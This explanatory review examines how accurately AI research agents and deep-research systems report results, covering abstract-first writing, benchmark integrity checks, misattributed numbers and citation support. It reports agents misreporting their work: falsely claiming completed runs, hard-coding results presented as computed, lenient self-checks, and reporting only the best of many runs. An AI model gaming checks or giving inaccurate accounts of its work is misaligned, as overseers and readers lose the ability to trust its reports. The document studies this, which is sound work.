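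Anyone measuring this would also need to compare the reports with the log. Suppose the abstract and results table give different figures in 5% of one model's reports and 20% of another's. The model with fewer mismatches can still have less accurate abstracts. If its tables match the log only 60% of the time, its abstracts can be right at most 65% of the time. If the other model's tables match the log 95% of the time, its abstracts are right at least 75% of the time.

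## Invented and misattributed results in papers written by AI

AI research agents save their code, results and often their notes, so researchers can check the agents' papers against these records. Outside readers can seldom check the tables in a human-written paper this way, because few authors publish their logs. In one recent benchmark, 114 of 135 AI-written papers failed an integrity check. A follow-up study suggests that most of the unsupported numbers in such papers are real results attached to the wrong experiment. Neither study tested whether writing the abstract first contributes to the problem.

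An invented result is one that no experiment, calculation or source produced. A misattributed number is in the record but belongs to a different experiment, measure or run from the one named in the text. Suppose the spelling report's abstract gives a 23% fall in errors. The number is misattributed if the model took it from a line in the log about the share of pupils in Year 5, and invented if the model made it up.

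### A system that writes the abstract first

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, describe a system that produces a complete machine-learning paper for about $15. Researchers at the Tokyo company Sakana AI built it with university colleagues. It works in this order:

1. The system starts from a small working program that a person supplies, proposes an idea and plans experiments.
2. It edits the program and runs an experiment. It then takes notes on the results, as in a lab journal, and uses them to plan the next experiment, for up to five rounds.
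3. It draws figures and notes what each one shows.
4. It writes the title and abstract, then the introduction, background, method, experimental setup, results and conclusion. It criticises and revises each section once before starting the next.
5. It searches for references and writes the related work section.
6. It revises the whole draft again, starting with the title and abstract.

Lu and colleagues describe the writing stage as starting with the introduction, but the code shows that the system writes the abstract first. It already has notes and figures from all its experiments by then, so this is a case where the results exist before the abstract. When the system writes the results section, it can see both the notes and its own abstract.

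In the code, the instructions for the results section limit the model to results that it has run and saved in the logs. The instructions for the abstract are to explain what the problem is, why it is hard, how the paper solves it and how the experiments verify the solution, which assumes that the idea worked. When the model revises each section, including the abstract, it is also told to fix numbers that have no source in the logs. But the revision instructions forbid placeholders, so unlike researchers writing a registered report, the model has to fill every gap straight away.

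In the second pass, the model revises the abstract with a full draft available, much as a human author would. It then revises the other sections, including the results, without returning to the abstract. If it noticed at this stage that the final average in the spelling trial was 8.2 errors and not 7.7, it would correct the table, but the abstract would still give a fall of 23%. Moving the abstract to the end of the list of sections in the code would avoid this.

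### Correct figures and invented hardware

Lu and colleagues examined in detail one paper that the system had produced using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper was about diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. Every figure in its main results table matched the experimental logs, correctly rounded to three decimal places. The paper also correctly reported a 12.8% reduction, from 0.989 to 0.862, on a measure where lower is better.

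The system also wrote in the paper that the experiments ran on V100 processors. They ran on H100s, and the system had no way of knowing which it was using. It guessed the version of a software library without checking. On another dataset, where the same measure rose from 0.090 to 0.093, it wrongly described the change as a "3.3% improvement".

The hardware error and the false improvement need different checks. The system had a full record of its experiments, but the notes didn't name the processor, so for that claim it was in the same position as a system with no results. In the sentence about the improvement, both figures were real and the size of the change was right, but the system described a worse result as a better one. A program that only checked whether 0.090 and 0.093 appeared in the log would pass that sentence.

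The paper did disclose that the new method took more computing power, and it included every experiment, even intermediate ones that human authors would usually leave out.

A single paper can't show how often the system makes such mistakes, and Lu and colleagues did not check the abstract separately. But this paper shows that a system can write the abstract first and still copy its main results correctly. Lu and colleagues judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the best papers, while those by DeepSeek Coder and Llama 3.1 405B often lacked whole sections or results.

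An independent test of Sakana's AI Scientist found more serious problems. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) used the system with GPT-4o to study ways of saving energy in recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. Coding errors caused five of the twelve experiments to fail, and the others often produced flawed or misleading results. Several of the system's papers contained invented numbers. In one experiment meant to save energy, the system reported better accuracy while using more computing resources.

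Some papers contained template text such as "Conclusions Here", despite the instruction to leave no placeholders. This looks careless but does less harm than an invented number, because nobody would mistake it for a finding.

### A proposal before the experiments

*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of the AI Scientist that writes its own starting program. The paper compares this version's first stage to writing an abstract or a grant proposal before committing to a particular experiment. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper on both versions, adds that these proposals include the results the system expects.

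The newer version therefore writes something like an abstract before it has any results, and a real abstract once it has them. The first doesn't mislead anyone as long as it is labelled as a hypothesis, but the expected results could remain in the finished paper.

In one well-documented example, a paper written by an AI system reported that the system's own idea had failed. The system had proposed that adding a penalty during training would help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts, but in its experiments the penalty brought no significant improvement and sometimes did harm. The developers submitted the paper and two others to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers gave it 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the developers withdrew it as they had agreed in advance.

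The system behaved like the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study that dropped their first claims, but this case is weak evidence of what it usually does. The workshop was about negative results, and the developers had put its theme in the prompt. They also ran each idea several times and picked the best paper to submit.

Yamada and colleagues still found errors in the paper. One figure showed one type of model clearly outperforming another, which contradicted the text, and the caption of another figure misinterpreted the data. About 57% of the test data also overlapped with the training data, which could make the results unreliable. The two reviews they published mention none of these problems. Reviewers could have spotted the contradictory figure by reading the paper carefully, but they would have had to examine the code to find the overlap.

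Unlike the earlier version, the newer one has a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 write the whole paper in a single pass, followed by rounds of revision. The abstract comes near the top, so the model probably writes it before the results section, although its hidden reasoning may already contain a draft.

This change does not show whether the writing method affects accuracy, because the developers changed the models and the way the system ran experiments at the same time, and they did not compare how often the two versions misreported results. In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues compare papers by the scores of an automated reviewer that reads the finished paper, so a well-written paper with an invented number could score highly.

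### Checks on 135 papers

Newer benchmarks cover many more papers. In MLR-Bench (2025), agents chose their own research ideas and wrote papers, which other language models scored. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites it as reporting invented or invalid results in roughly 80% of the tasks that coding agents attempted. That figure counts invented and invalid results together, so it doesn't show how often the agents invented results.

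Lee and colleagues built a benchmark from 15 unsolved research problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nearly all came from scientists with ties to US national laboratories, who proposed follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a detailed task description. The agent had to submit a new paper with its own code and logs.

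The agents were told in advance that every number in the paper had to match an entry in the logs. They had no time limit, and the researchers restarted them up to five times so they could review and improve their work. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, then judged each submission four times against a detailed list of requirements.

None of the 135 submissions met all the requirements, and 114 failed the integrity check. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers had each kind of fault. A paper can have both.

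| Agent | Passed the integrity check | Numbers contradicted the record | Falsely claimed completed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 12 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

Numbers in 85 papers contradicted the record, 68 papers claimed work that the agent had not done, and 90 did not match their code. Outright cheating was much rarer and appeared in only two submissions, where results were written directly into the code and presented as though the code had calculated them.

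A paper failed if it broke a single rule, so failing doesn't mean that most of its contents were false. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found that 469 of 2,376 individual integrity checks had failed, about one in five. But the strict standard doesn't explain the differences between agents. If papers had needed to pass only 90% of the checks, GPT-6 Astra would have had 13 passing papers, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 would have had nine each. The other six agents would still have had none.

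Many failures misdescribed real work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a paper that reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. Another reported ten repeated runs when there had been nine. In the spelling trial, this would be like reporting ten schools when only nine had sent in their results. The 18% fall might be correct, but the reader would think it rested on more evidence than it did.

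Agents differed widely, which suggests that inaccurate reporting isn't inevitable. Claude Opus 5.5 had four papers that passed, while Claude Opus 5 had none. GPT-6 Astra never failed the checks of whether the paper matched the code, while the six agents with no passing papers failed them 56% to 84% of the time. Some of the gap may come from the software around the models. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that failures to run an automatic completeness check were much more common for some Claude agents than for others.

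Claude Opus 4.8 failed on all 15 papers here, but Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents running the same model had hidden or misrepresented results. Both findings can be true because an agent can get the number of runs wrong without trying to hide anything.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

An integrity verdict shows that a paper failed but not where its wrong numbers came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore selected 256 numbers from papers in the benchmark and had people look for each one in the agent's files.

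| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the result that the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value appears only as a different result or setting | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting in the paper or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 had the wrong source, or 89%. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had already matched to a result. After adjusting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed. They give several examples:

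| The number in the paper | What it was in the agent's files |
|---|---|
| An average error of 0.045 | A standard deviation, which measures spread, from another run |
| A score of 0.9992 for the new method | The score of the method it was supposed to improve on |
| An average over three runs | The result of a single run |
| An error of 0.144 for a control | The error of a different version of the model |
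| A multiplier of 1.57 | A step that took 1.57 seconds |
| A result of 0.1000 | A setting used in training |

Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that they can't prove any of the six numbers that nobody could find were invented. Some came from earlier publications, and the agents may have calculated others while writing without saving the working.

The estimate of four in five may be too high. The agents' result files are so large that an invented number will often match something in them by chance, and the people labelling it could then record it as misattributed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues created deliberately wrong numbers by slightly changing ones in the papers, and about 88% of these also appeared somewhere in the result files. This is close to the 89% of unsupported numbers that had a wrong source.

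The changed numbers were close to ones in the papers, so a number invented from scratch might match less often. An agent could easily confuse the new method's score with the old one's, because both measure the same thing, but it is less likely to have taken a multiplier from a line recording how long a step took. Some of the 47 are therefore convincing cases of misattribution, but others could be inventions that matched by accident.

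The sample also left out whole numbers and any number with fewer than two significant digits. It could include a 23% fall in errors, but not a count of 412 pupils. The study therefore didn't cover mistakes such as reporting ten runs instead of nine, or claims without numbers, such as the V100 processors. So the finding that most unsupported numbers are misattributed doesn't extend to every false statement in a paper.

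The labels seem fairly reliable. A second person labelled 48 of the numbers without seeing the first person's answers, and the two agreed on 94%, though the first had revised four labels after a check against the written rules. Both were on the research team, and the numbers came from only 18 papers.

Misattribution makes searching the log for a figure much less useful, because finding the figure there doesn't show that it belongs to the result the paper describes.

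### How much depends on the judge

The figure of 114 failures comes from one judge, GPT-6 Astra, which was also the agent with the most passing papers. To see how much this mattered, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions using the same instructions and requirements. Claude passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The judges agreed on 22 papers, and Claude passed seven of the other eight.

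Random variation is unlikely to be the main reason the two judges disagreed. When GPT-6 Astra judged the same submission four times, all four verdicts agreed on 90% of the individual checks. Claude was also highly consistent on the few papers it judged more than once. The two models applied the requirements differently. No expert settled the disagreements, so it isn't clear which judge was more accurate.

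| Who made the agent | Papers | Integrity checks failed: GPT-6 Astra as judge | Integrity checks failed: Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Makers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order, so the OpenAI judge alone doesn't explain OpenAI's lead. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's models, as it would be if it favoured its own maker, but the difference between groups was not statistically significant. The judges also ran in different software, which may have affected their verdicts.

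The exact number of failures is therefore uncertain, though the second judge still failed 18 of the 30 papers. These 30 don't give a failure rate for the whole benchmark, because Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately included some papers that had passed.

A judge can also miss errors outside a paper's main findings. GPT-6 Astra made only two or three checks per paper on whether numbers matched their sources. Papers by Claude Opus 5.5 failed 14% of these checks, not far above the 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran their automatic checker on all the eligible numbers, it confirmed the source of only 14% of those in Claude Opus 5.5's papers, compared with 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's. The checker fails to confirm many correct numbers, so the 14% it confirmed is a minimum, not an accuracy rate.

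Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Claude Opus 5.5 may report its headline numbers correctly while much of the rest is harder to trace. They present this as a hypothesis because they didn't label enough of that agent's numbers to test it. If they are right, an abstract could be more accurate than the body of the paper, and a reader who checked only the abstract's figures would trust the body too much.

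### Whether writing order is to blame

None of these studies compared papers written abstract first with papers written abstract last, and none reports separate error rates for abstracts. The original AI Scientist always writes the abstract first, so it offers no comparison. The agents in *Into the Unknown* organised their own writing, and neither Lee nor Alfaqeeh and their colleagues analysed the order the agents chose. These studies give good evidence that AI agents often misreport their work, but they can't show that writing the abstract first is a cause.

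Several other explanations are at least as plausible.

**Missing records.** An agent that didn't save a detail may fill it in when it writes the paper, as the AI Scientist did with the processors it used. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 submissions lacked some of the required files or records. Missing records can't be the whole explanation, though, because 21 papers passed the integrity check and only seven submissions had complete records, so at least 14 papers passed with some records missing.

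The AI Scientist's automated reviewer criticised the diffusion paper for having too few ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see whether they matter. Lu and colleagues suggest using such reviews to improve a project. An agent that can run more experiments can respond honestly, but one that can only edit the text might invent results to satisfy the reviewer. Lu and colleagues don't report this happening in the diffusion paper. In *Into the Unknown*, the agents had no outside reviewer during the work, although they were asked at each restart to assess whether their submission was complete.

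**Confusion among many results** is the explanation that fits misattribution best. An agent may have thousands of numbers in its files, many with similar labels. In one case, the value 0.1000 appeared 24 times. If confusion builds up as a project goes on, longer runs should produce worse papers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found no such link once they accounted for the agent and the problem, although papers that passed the integrity check took a median of 2.3 hours and those that failed took a median of 9.2. Confusion could still be a cause, because running time is only a rough guide to how many similar results an agent has to keep apart.

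An agent that runs many versions of an experiment can report the most favourable one. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another study, InnovationEval (2026), in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all.

An agent that plans ten runs, completes nine and reports ten may have copied the number from its plan. Lee and colleagues describe a related mistake by Claude Fable 5. Its launch script left out four planned experiments, and it built its completeness check from that script instead of the plan. The check therefore showed 41 of 41 runs finished, although those four had never started. They also read the working logs of 64 submissions and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58.

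An agent that writes the abstract last could still introduce errors from its plan, which it also writes before doing the work. For example, if the agent copied a mistaken number of runs from the plan into the paper, moving the abstract to the end would not correct the number.

The order of writing could still affect how an error spreads. Suppose the spelling log gives a final average of 8.2 for all pupils and 7.7 for Year 5. A model that writes the abstract first might mistakenly use the Year 5 average, report a fall of 23%, and repeat that figure in the table. A model that starts with the table could make the same mistake there and repeat it in the abstract. Writing the abstract first would cause more errors only if it made the model more likely to choose the wrong average, perhaps because the model hadn't yet set out the results side by side.

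Researchers could test this using the folders that the agents in *Into the Unknown* left behind, which Lee and colleagues have released. They would remove the finished paper and any drafts from each folder, then have the same model write two new papers from what remained, one starting with the abstract and the other with the results. Both papers would draw on the same experiments and files, so the records couldn't explain any difference between them. People who didn't know which paper was which would then trace the numbers in each abstract and results section separately. They would need to include whole numbers to catch mistakes such as ten runs instead of nine.

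## Executive summaries in deep-research reports

Deep-research agents, such as those from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, are AI systems that answer a request by searching the web many times and then writing a long report with citations. They rarely run experiments, so their record consists of the sources they find and the notes they take. An agent usually has both before it writes an executive summary, which makes this a results-first case. Readers can check a claim by opening the cited page, and researchers who do this find that the page often doesn't support the claim. The little evidence on conclusions suggests that they are less reliable than the individual facts they are based on.

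### From the source to the summary

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe the work as a loop:

1. The agent plans its next step and writes search queries.
2. An outside search engine returns pages.
3. The agent summarises what it found and uses this to plan the next search.
4. When it stops searching, it writes the report.

Suppose someone asks for a report on spelling tools, and one source describes the school trial in which errors fell 18% among 412 pupils at one school. An error can enter at several points before the finding reaches the executive summary:

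| Where the error enters | Example |
|---|---|
| In the source | The page is itself an AI-written report that invented a 23% fall |
| Between source and note | The note records the 18% fall but not that the trial covered one school |
| Between note and body | The body attributes the 18% to a different tool |
| Between body and summary | The summary claims that spelling tools work for children in general |

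Each step depends on what the previous one kept. If each of the three hand-overs preserved a claim 95% of the time, independently of the others, about 86% of claims would reach the summary intact. An agent that summarises its notes directly avoids one hand-over, but it cannot check the summary against the body.

The step that causes the most failures depends on the task. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) labels each failed run by the first stage at which the agent could no longer recover. On BrowseComp, a set of questions with answers that are hard to find online, about 78% of failures began with a poor choice of search direction. On GAIA, the test of general assistants, only about 6% did, and more of the failures came when the agent put its findings together. Both tests ask for short answers, so the split could differ for long reports.

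### Documented writing orders

STORM, a system from Stanford University, writes its opening summary last (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*). A model first simulates conversations between a writer and an expert who answers from web sources. It then drafts an outline from the topic alone and uses the conversations to improve it. The model writes the sections in parallel, each from the sources that best match its headings. After joining the sections and removing repetition, it summarises the whole article to produce the lead section, Wikipedia's term for the opening summary.

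When the model writes the executive summary after the body, it can't adjust the body to match the summary. The outline is also low-risk because it contains headings but no findings.

Shao and colleagues also tried removing the outline stage and generating the whole article from the conversations. Without the outline, the generated articles contained 7.4% of the names and other specific terms in the human-written ones, down from 14.1%. Scores for relevance and coverage also fell, while the score for organisation hardly changed. This is evidence for outlining an article and researching it section by section, but it doesn't show when to write the lead, because they didn't test a version that wrote the lead first.

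Open Deep Research, an open-source agent from LangChain, plans a report's structure and researches each section separately. In the version LangChain released in early 2025, the model wrote the introduction and conclusion after the researched sections, with access to those sections.

Han, Chen and colleagues at Google (2025) took nearly the opposite approach in *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion*. Their agent starts by writing a draft report mostly from what the model already knows. It uses the draft to decide what to search for, then revises the draft with the answer, and repeats this for up to 20 rounds. "Diffusion" in the title refers to image generators that begin with noise and gradually remove it. At the end, the agent writes a final report from its plan, the answers and the revisions.

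The agent therefore writes the first draft before it has any results, by design. For the spelling report, the draft might contain an invented 23% fall in errors, which the agent would replace if a search turned up the trial. But a draft can also mislead the search, because an agent that looks for reasons why spelling tools cut errors by 23% may never find a page that gives the figure as 18%.

Drafting early seems to produce reports that people prefer. When Han and colleagues had their agent write a draft first, its win rate against OpenAI's Deep Research rose from 60.9% to 69.1% on one set of report-writing tasks and from 59.8% to 74.5% on another. Its accuracy on GAIA also rose, from 63.0% to 69.1%. The researchers calibrated a language model against human ratings and used it to judge how helpful and complete the reports were, with accuracy only one part of helpfulness. The study doesn't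 report the most important figure for this section, which is how many unsupported claims from the first draft survived into the final report.

None of the commercial systems in these studies appears to disclose whether it writes its executive summary before or after the body of the report. Han and colleagues call the products from OpenAI, Perplexity and Grok "largely black box". Zhan and colleagues had to reconstruct what the agents did from the web pages that users see, and Grok's page didn't show its planning.

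### How early errors spread

Zhan and colleagues sort the errors they found into four types:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | The sources don't support a claim, or the cited source doesn't | The report cites the trial for a 23% fall |
| Noise-induced | The agent finds relevant evidence but neglects it | It ignores a page showing no improvement in essays |
| Intent | The agent misreads or overlooks part of the request | Asked about primary schools, it searches for universities |
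| Propagation | A later step builds on an earlier false claim | It searches for reasons for the 23% fall |

The benchmark has 100 queries. Of these, 75 come from existing tests and are the ones on which two open-source agents made the most errors. The other 25 are answerable questions with a detail altered to make them unanswerable. The research agents tested on the benchmark came from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Alibaba, xAI and Salesforce, and only Salesforce's was open source.

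Between 10% and 15% of the agents' claims had no support in anything they had retrieved, and another 7% to 21% cited the wrong source. The rates are probably lower for everyday requests, because the researchers deliberately chose queries that cause errors.

The unanswerable queries resemble a request for the results of a trial that never took place. Each agent had two attempts. Google's Gemini recognised none of the 25 as unanswerable, and OpenAI's agent recognised seven. Salesforce's agent did best with 20, but it also failed to answer any of the 25 similar questions that did have answers. So an agent with web access can still report a finding that doesn't exist, and an agent that often declines to answer may not be good at telling when it should.

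False claims rarely propagated in the five systems whose plans were visible, where at most 1.8% of planned steps built on an earlier false claim. But when Zhan and colleagues traced chains of related errors to their origins, they found that more than 57% of the starting errors in the Gemini and OpenAI runs came from the first third of the run.

This looks like the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues found in short answers, but the evidence is weaker. An early error has more later steps to affect, so many chains would likely begin early even if early errors were no more harmful than late ones. The researchers also linked two claims when software classified the later claim as following from the earlier one, but the agent may have misread the same source twice, as with an abstract and a table that share a wrong figure. Removing the early error and rerunning the remaining steps would show whether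 it caused the later error.

The agents also used less of what they found in later searches, even when it was more relevant to the question, and they preferred evidence that many sources repeated. Among the most relevant groups of passages, they ignored 84% of the small groups and 74% of the large ones. If nine news stories reported a fall of 23% and only the trial's own report gave 18%, an agent with this bias could easily put the wrong figure in its summary without inventing anything.

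### Invented content and unsupported citations

Finding good sources doesn't guarantee an accurate report. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), by the OPPO AI Agent Team, analyses about 1,000 reports and identifies 14 kinds of failure. More than 39% of failures arose while the agent was writing and more than 32% while it was finding and checking evidence. A common writing failure was professional-sounding content with no support.

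The OPPO team scored each agent on 100 tasks by converting its number of errors E into a score:

score = 100 × cos(E/100 × 90°)

Working backwards from the published scores gives these error counts:

| Agent | Reasoning errors | Retrieval errors | Writing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 29 | 15 | 29 |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 23 | 46 | 70 |
| o3 Deep Research | 47 | 74 | 71 |
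| Perplexity Deep Research | 66 | 59 | 80 |
| Kimi K2 | 23 | 38 | 87 |

Kimi K2 made fewer reasoning errors than Gemini but three times as many writing errors. An agent can understand the request well and still write a report that its evidence doesn't support. All five systems are now old, so the counts are weak evidence about current products.

In the more recent *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search tool, asked for reports with citations, and had another model compare each claim with the cited page. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic. But their cited pages supported the claims only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time.

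More searching made this worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of times two models could use their tools:

| Maximum tool calls | Claims supported: GPT-5.4 | Claims supported: Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

They suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. If so, deep-research reports have a version of the problem that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in AI-written papers, where real numbers ended up attached to the wrong experiment.

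An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, and the method probably counts some good claims as unsupported. It applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the citation may not have been meant to cover. It also counts a claim as unsupported when the judge is unsure. Newer models may do better.

In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) had four commercial agents from 2025 write the kind of company report that investment banks produce. They separated claims that the source didn't contain from claims that nobody could check, for instance because the link was dead or too general.

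| Agent | Supported by the cited source | Missing from the cited source | Could not be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% |
| Gemini | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| Grok | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% |

For all four agents, claims that depended on a number were supported less often than other claims. For Perplexity, 73.7% of the claims that depended on a number were supported, compared with 88.7% of the others. This is a particular concern for executive summaries, which tend to lead with figures.

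Checking citations one at a time can miss that a summary is one-sided. For example, an executive summary could cite and correctly describe three real studies that favour spelling tools, but leave out three that found no benefit. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues (2025) examined how AI search engines and deep-research agents answer questions on which people disagree. The deep-research modes were less overconfident than ordinary AI search, but their answers were still highly one-sided. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%.

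### Whether conclusions are less reliable

An executive summary contains more conclusions than most of the pages below it, so it matters whether agents get conclusions wrong more often than facts. The most direct evidence comes from an evaluation of Kosmos, an Edison Scientific system that analyses a dataset and searches the literature for up to 12 hours. Its agents store their findings in shared notes, and Kosmos writes its reports after the research is finished.

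Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check them. The scientists didn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They accepted a statement if their own analysis or reading supported it. The paper gives percentages for each kind of statement, and only the counts below fit them:

| Kind of statement | Accurate | Total | Share |
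|---|---|---|---|
| From data analysis | 47 | 55 | 85.5% |
| From the literature | 23 | 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 | 102 | 79.4% |

The paper's own abstract reports only the 79.4%, so someone who read no further wouldn't learn that the system's interpretations were much less accurate than its facts.

With only 19 synthesis statements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The three reports came from one system, and its developer ran the evaluation. Mitchener and colleagues didn't record whether a statement appeared in a summary or further down, so the rate is for synthesis statements anywhere in a report, not just in its summary.

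A lower rate for conclusions is to be expected, though. The data and literature statements were accurate 84% of the time. If their errors were independent, a conclusion that combined three of them would have three correct premises only about 60% of the time. Mistakes in the reasoning could make more conclusions wrong.

A conclusion can also go too far when all its premises are correct. In one project, Kosmos analysed chemicals in the brains of cooled mice. Its estimates for the 15 most affected chemicals almost exactly matched those of the human scientists. It then concluded that the cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA rather than making new ones. But distinguishing the two takes measurements over time, and the data recorded levels at a single moment. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the data couldn't show which was happening.

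STORM had a similar weakness. A language model judged that the citations supported about 85% of STORM's sentences. Most of the unsupported sentences contained poor inferences or inaccurate paraphrases rather than invented facts. Experienced Wikipedia editors who reviewed the articles also found links between facts that no source had made. These links are hard to catch by checking citations because each linked fact has a real source.

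Each finance report ends in advice to buy, sell or hold a share. Haque and colleagues checked whether the price later moved in the direction of the buy and sell recommendations. After three months, Gemini had been right 72.7% of the time and OpenAI 63.3%, although OpenAI's claims had much better support. After six months, OpenAI had been right 76.9% of the time and Gemini 61.9%. Professional analysts at one firm had been right 64.5% of the time after three months and 53.3% after six. The reports with better-supported claims therefore didn't reliably give better recommendations.

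Share prices are a noisy test of recommendations, and a rising market makes "buy" advice look good. The agents also wrote their reports after the event, with instructions to use only earlier sources. Nearly all the sources they cited predated it, but an agent could have read later news without citing it. The comparison still shows why a summary's recommendation needs its own check, because verifying every figure in a report does not test its advice.

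### The Deloitte report

In July 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte gave Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations a review of the computer system that helps the government penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that didn't exist, including a book attributed to a law professor at his university. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

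The department published a corrected version in October. Deloitte had removed the quotation and the false references, and disclosed in the new version that it had used a language model through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

Rudge told *Guardian Australia* that Deloitte had replaced one false reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim hadn't come from any particular source.

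The recommendations may have survived when their references didn't because they rested mainly on other evidence, such as Deloitte's examination of the system and its documents, with the academic references added as background. In that case, the false references would be an embarrassing but limited fault. Alternatively, Deloitte may have settled on the claims first and then looked for sources to support them, both in the original report and in the correction, which would mean that the citations had never been the reason for the claims.

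The unchanged recommendations fit either explanation, and they don't show whether the advice was right. A claim can be true even if its first citation was false, but someone looking for sources to back an existing claim may overlook those that contradict it.

The case also isn't evidence about writing order, because the public accounts don't establish whether the executive summary was written before the body. People and a language model both contributed to the report, and Deloitte didn't present it as the work of a deep-research agent.

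A better test would trace each recommendation back to the findings and sources behind it. Any recommendation that depended on a false reference would need a new justification. Another reviewer, who hadn't seen the original advice, could then write recommendations from the corrected evidence. If the two sets agreed, that would be much stronger support for the advice than a corrected list of references.

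## Writing the summary last and other ways to tie it to the work

It is better to keep unsupported findings out of a summary than to correct the report's references after publication, when readers may already have acted on them. Writing the summary last lets a model do its calculations first and stops a wrong summary from influencing the body, but it can't supply the results of a trial that never took place. Preventing invented figures requires linking each figure to a file and leaving a gap in the text where no file exists.

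### Body first, summary on top

The simplest change is to have the model write the body first, then write the summary from it, and have a program move the summary to the top. With the spelling log in its prompt, the model can work out the 18% fall in the results section and repeat it in the abstract. It hasn't already put 23% in an abstract, so it has no earlier figure to make the table match. It can still misread the log or turn a correct result into a claim about children in general.

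Writing only the abstract last doesn't prevent all premature claims, because the introduction often states the main finding too. *Notes On Writing Effective Empirical Software Engineering Papers* (2025) suggests that human authors start with the results and discussion, leave the introduction and conclusion until near the end, and write the abstract last. Some AI systems don't follow this order. *Camyla* (2026) describes a system for medical imaging research in which a model writes the introduction from the research proposal, a description of the dataset and a report of the analysis. The results already exist by then, but the proposal may still contain expected results that the experiments didn't confirm.

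Developers can also build the order into training. *On Extractive and Abstractive Neural Document Summarization with Transformer Language Models* (2019) arranged its training text so that each summary came after the material it summarised, the reverse of the order in a published paper. Whole articles were too long for the model, so it wrote the abstract from the introduction and some extracted sentences. A summary written last can therefore still miss the results if the model doesn't have the full body in its context. Current models can take in far more text, but an agent working from notes may still lack the full body.

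### Experiments that change only the order

No published experiment appears to have changed only the order in which a whole report was written and then scored the report's accuracy. The best evidence comes from short answers.

*Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 problems that each hid three or four numbers in about 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The model had to find the numbers and put them into a formula such as (X + Y) × Z. One prompt asked for the reasoning before the answer, and the other asked for the answer first. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, got 91.8% of the problems right when it reasoned first and 29.4% when it answered first.

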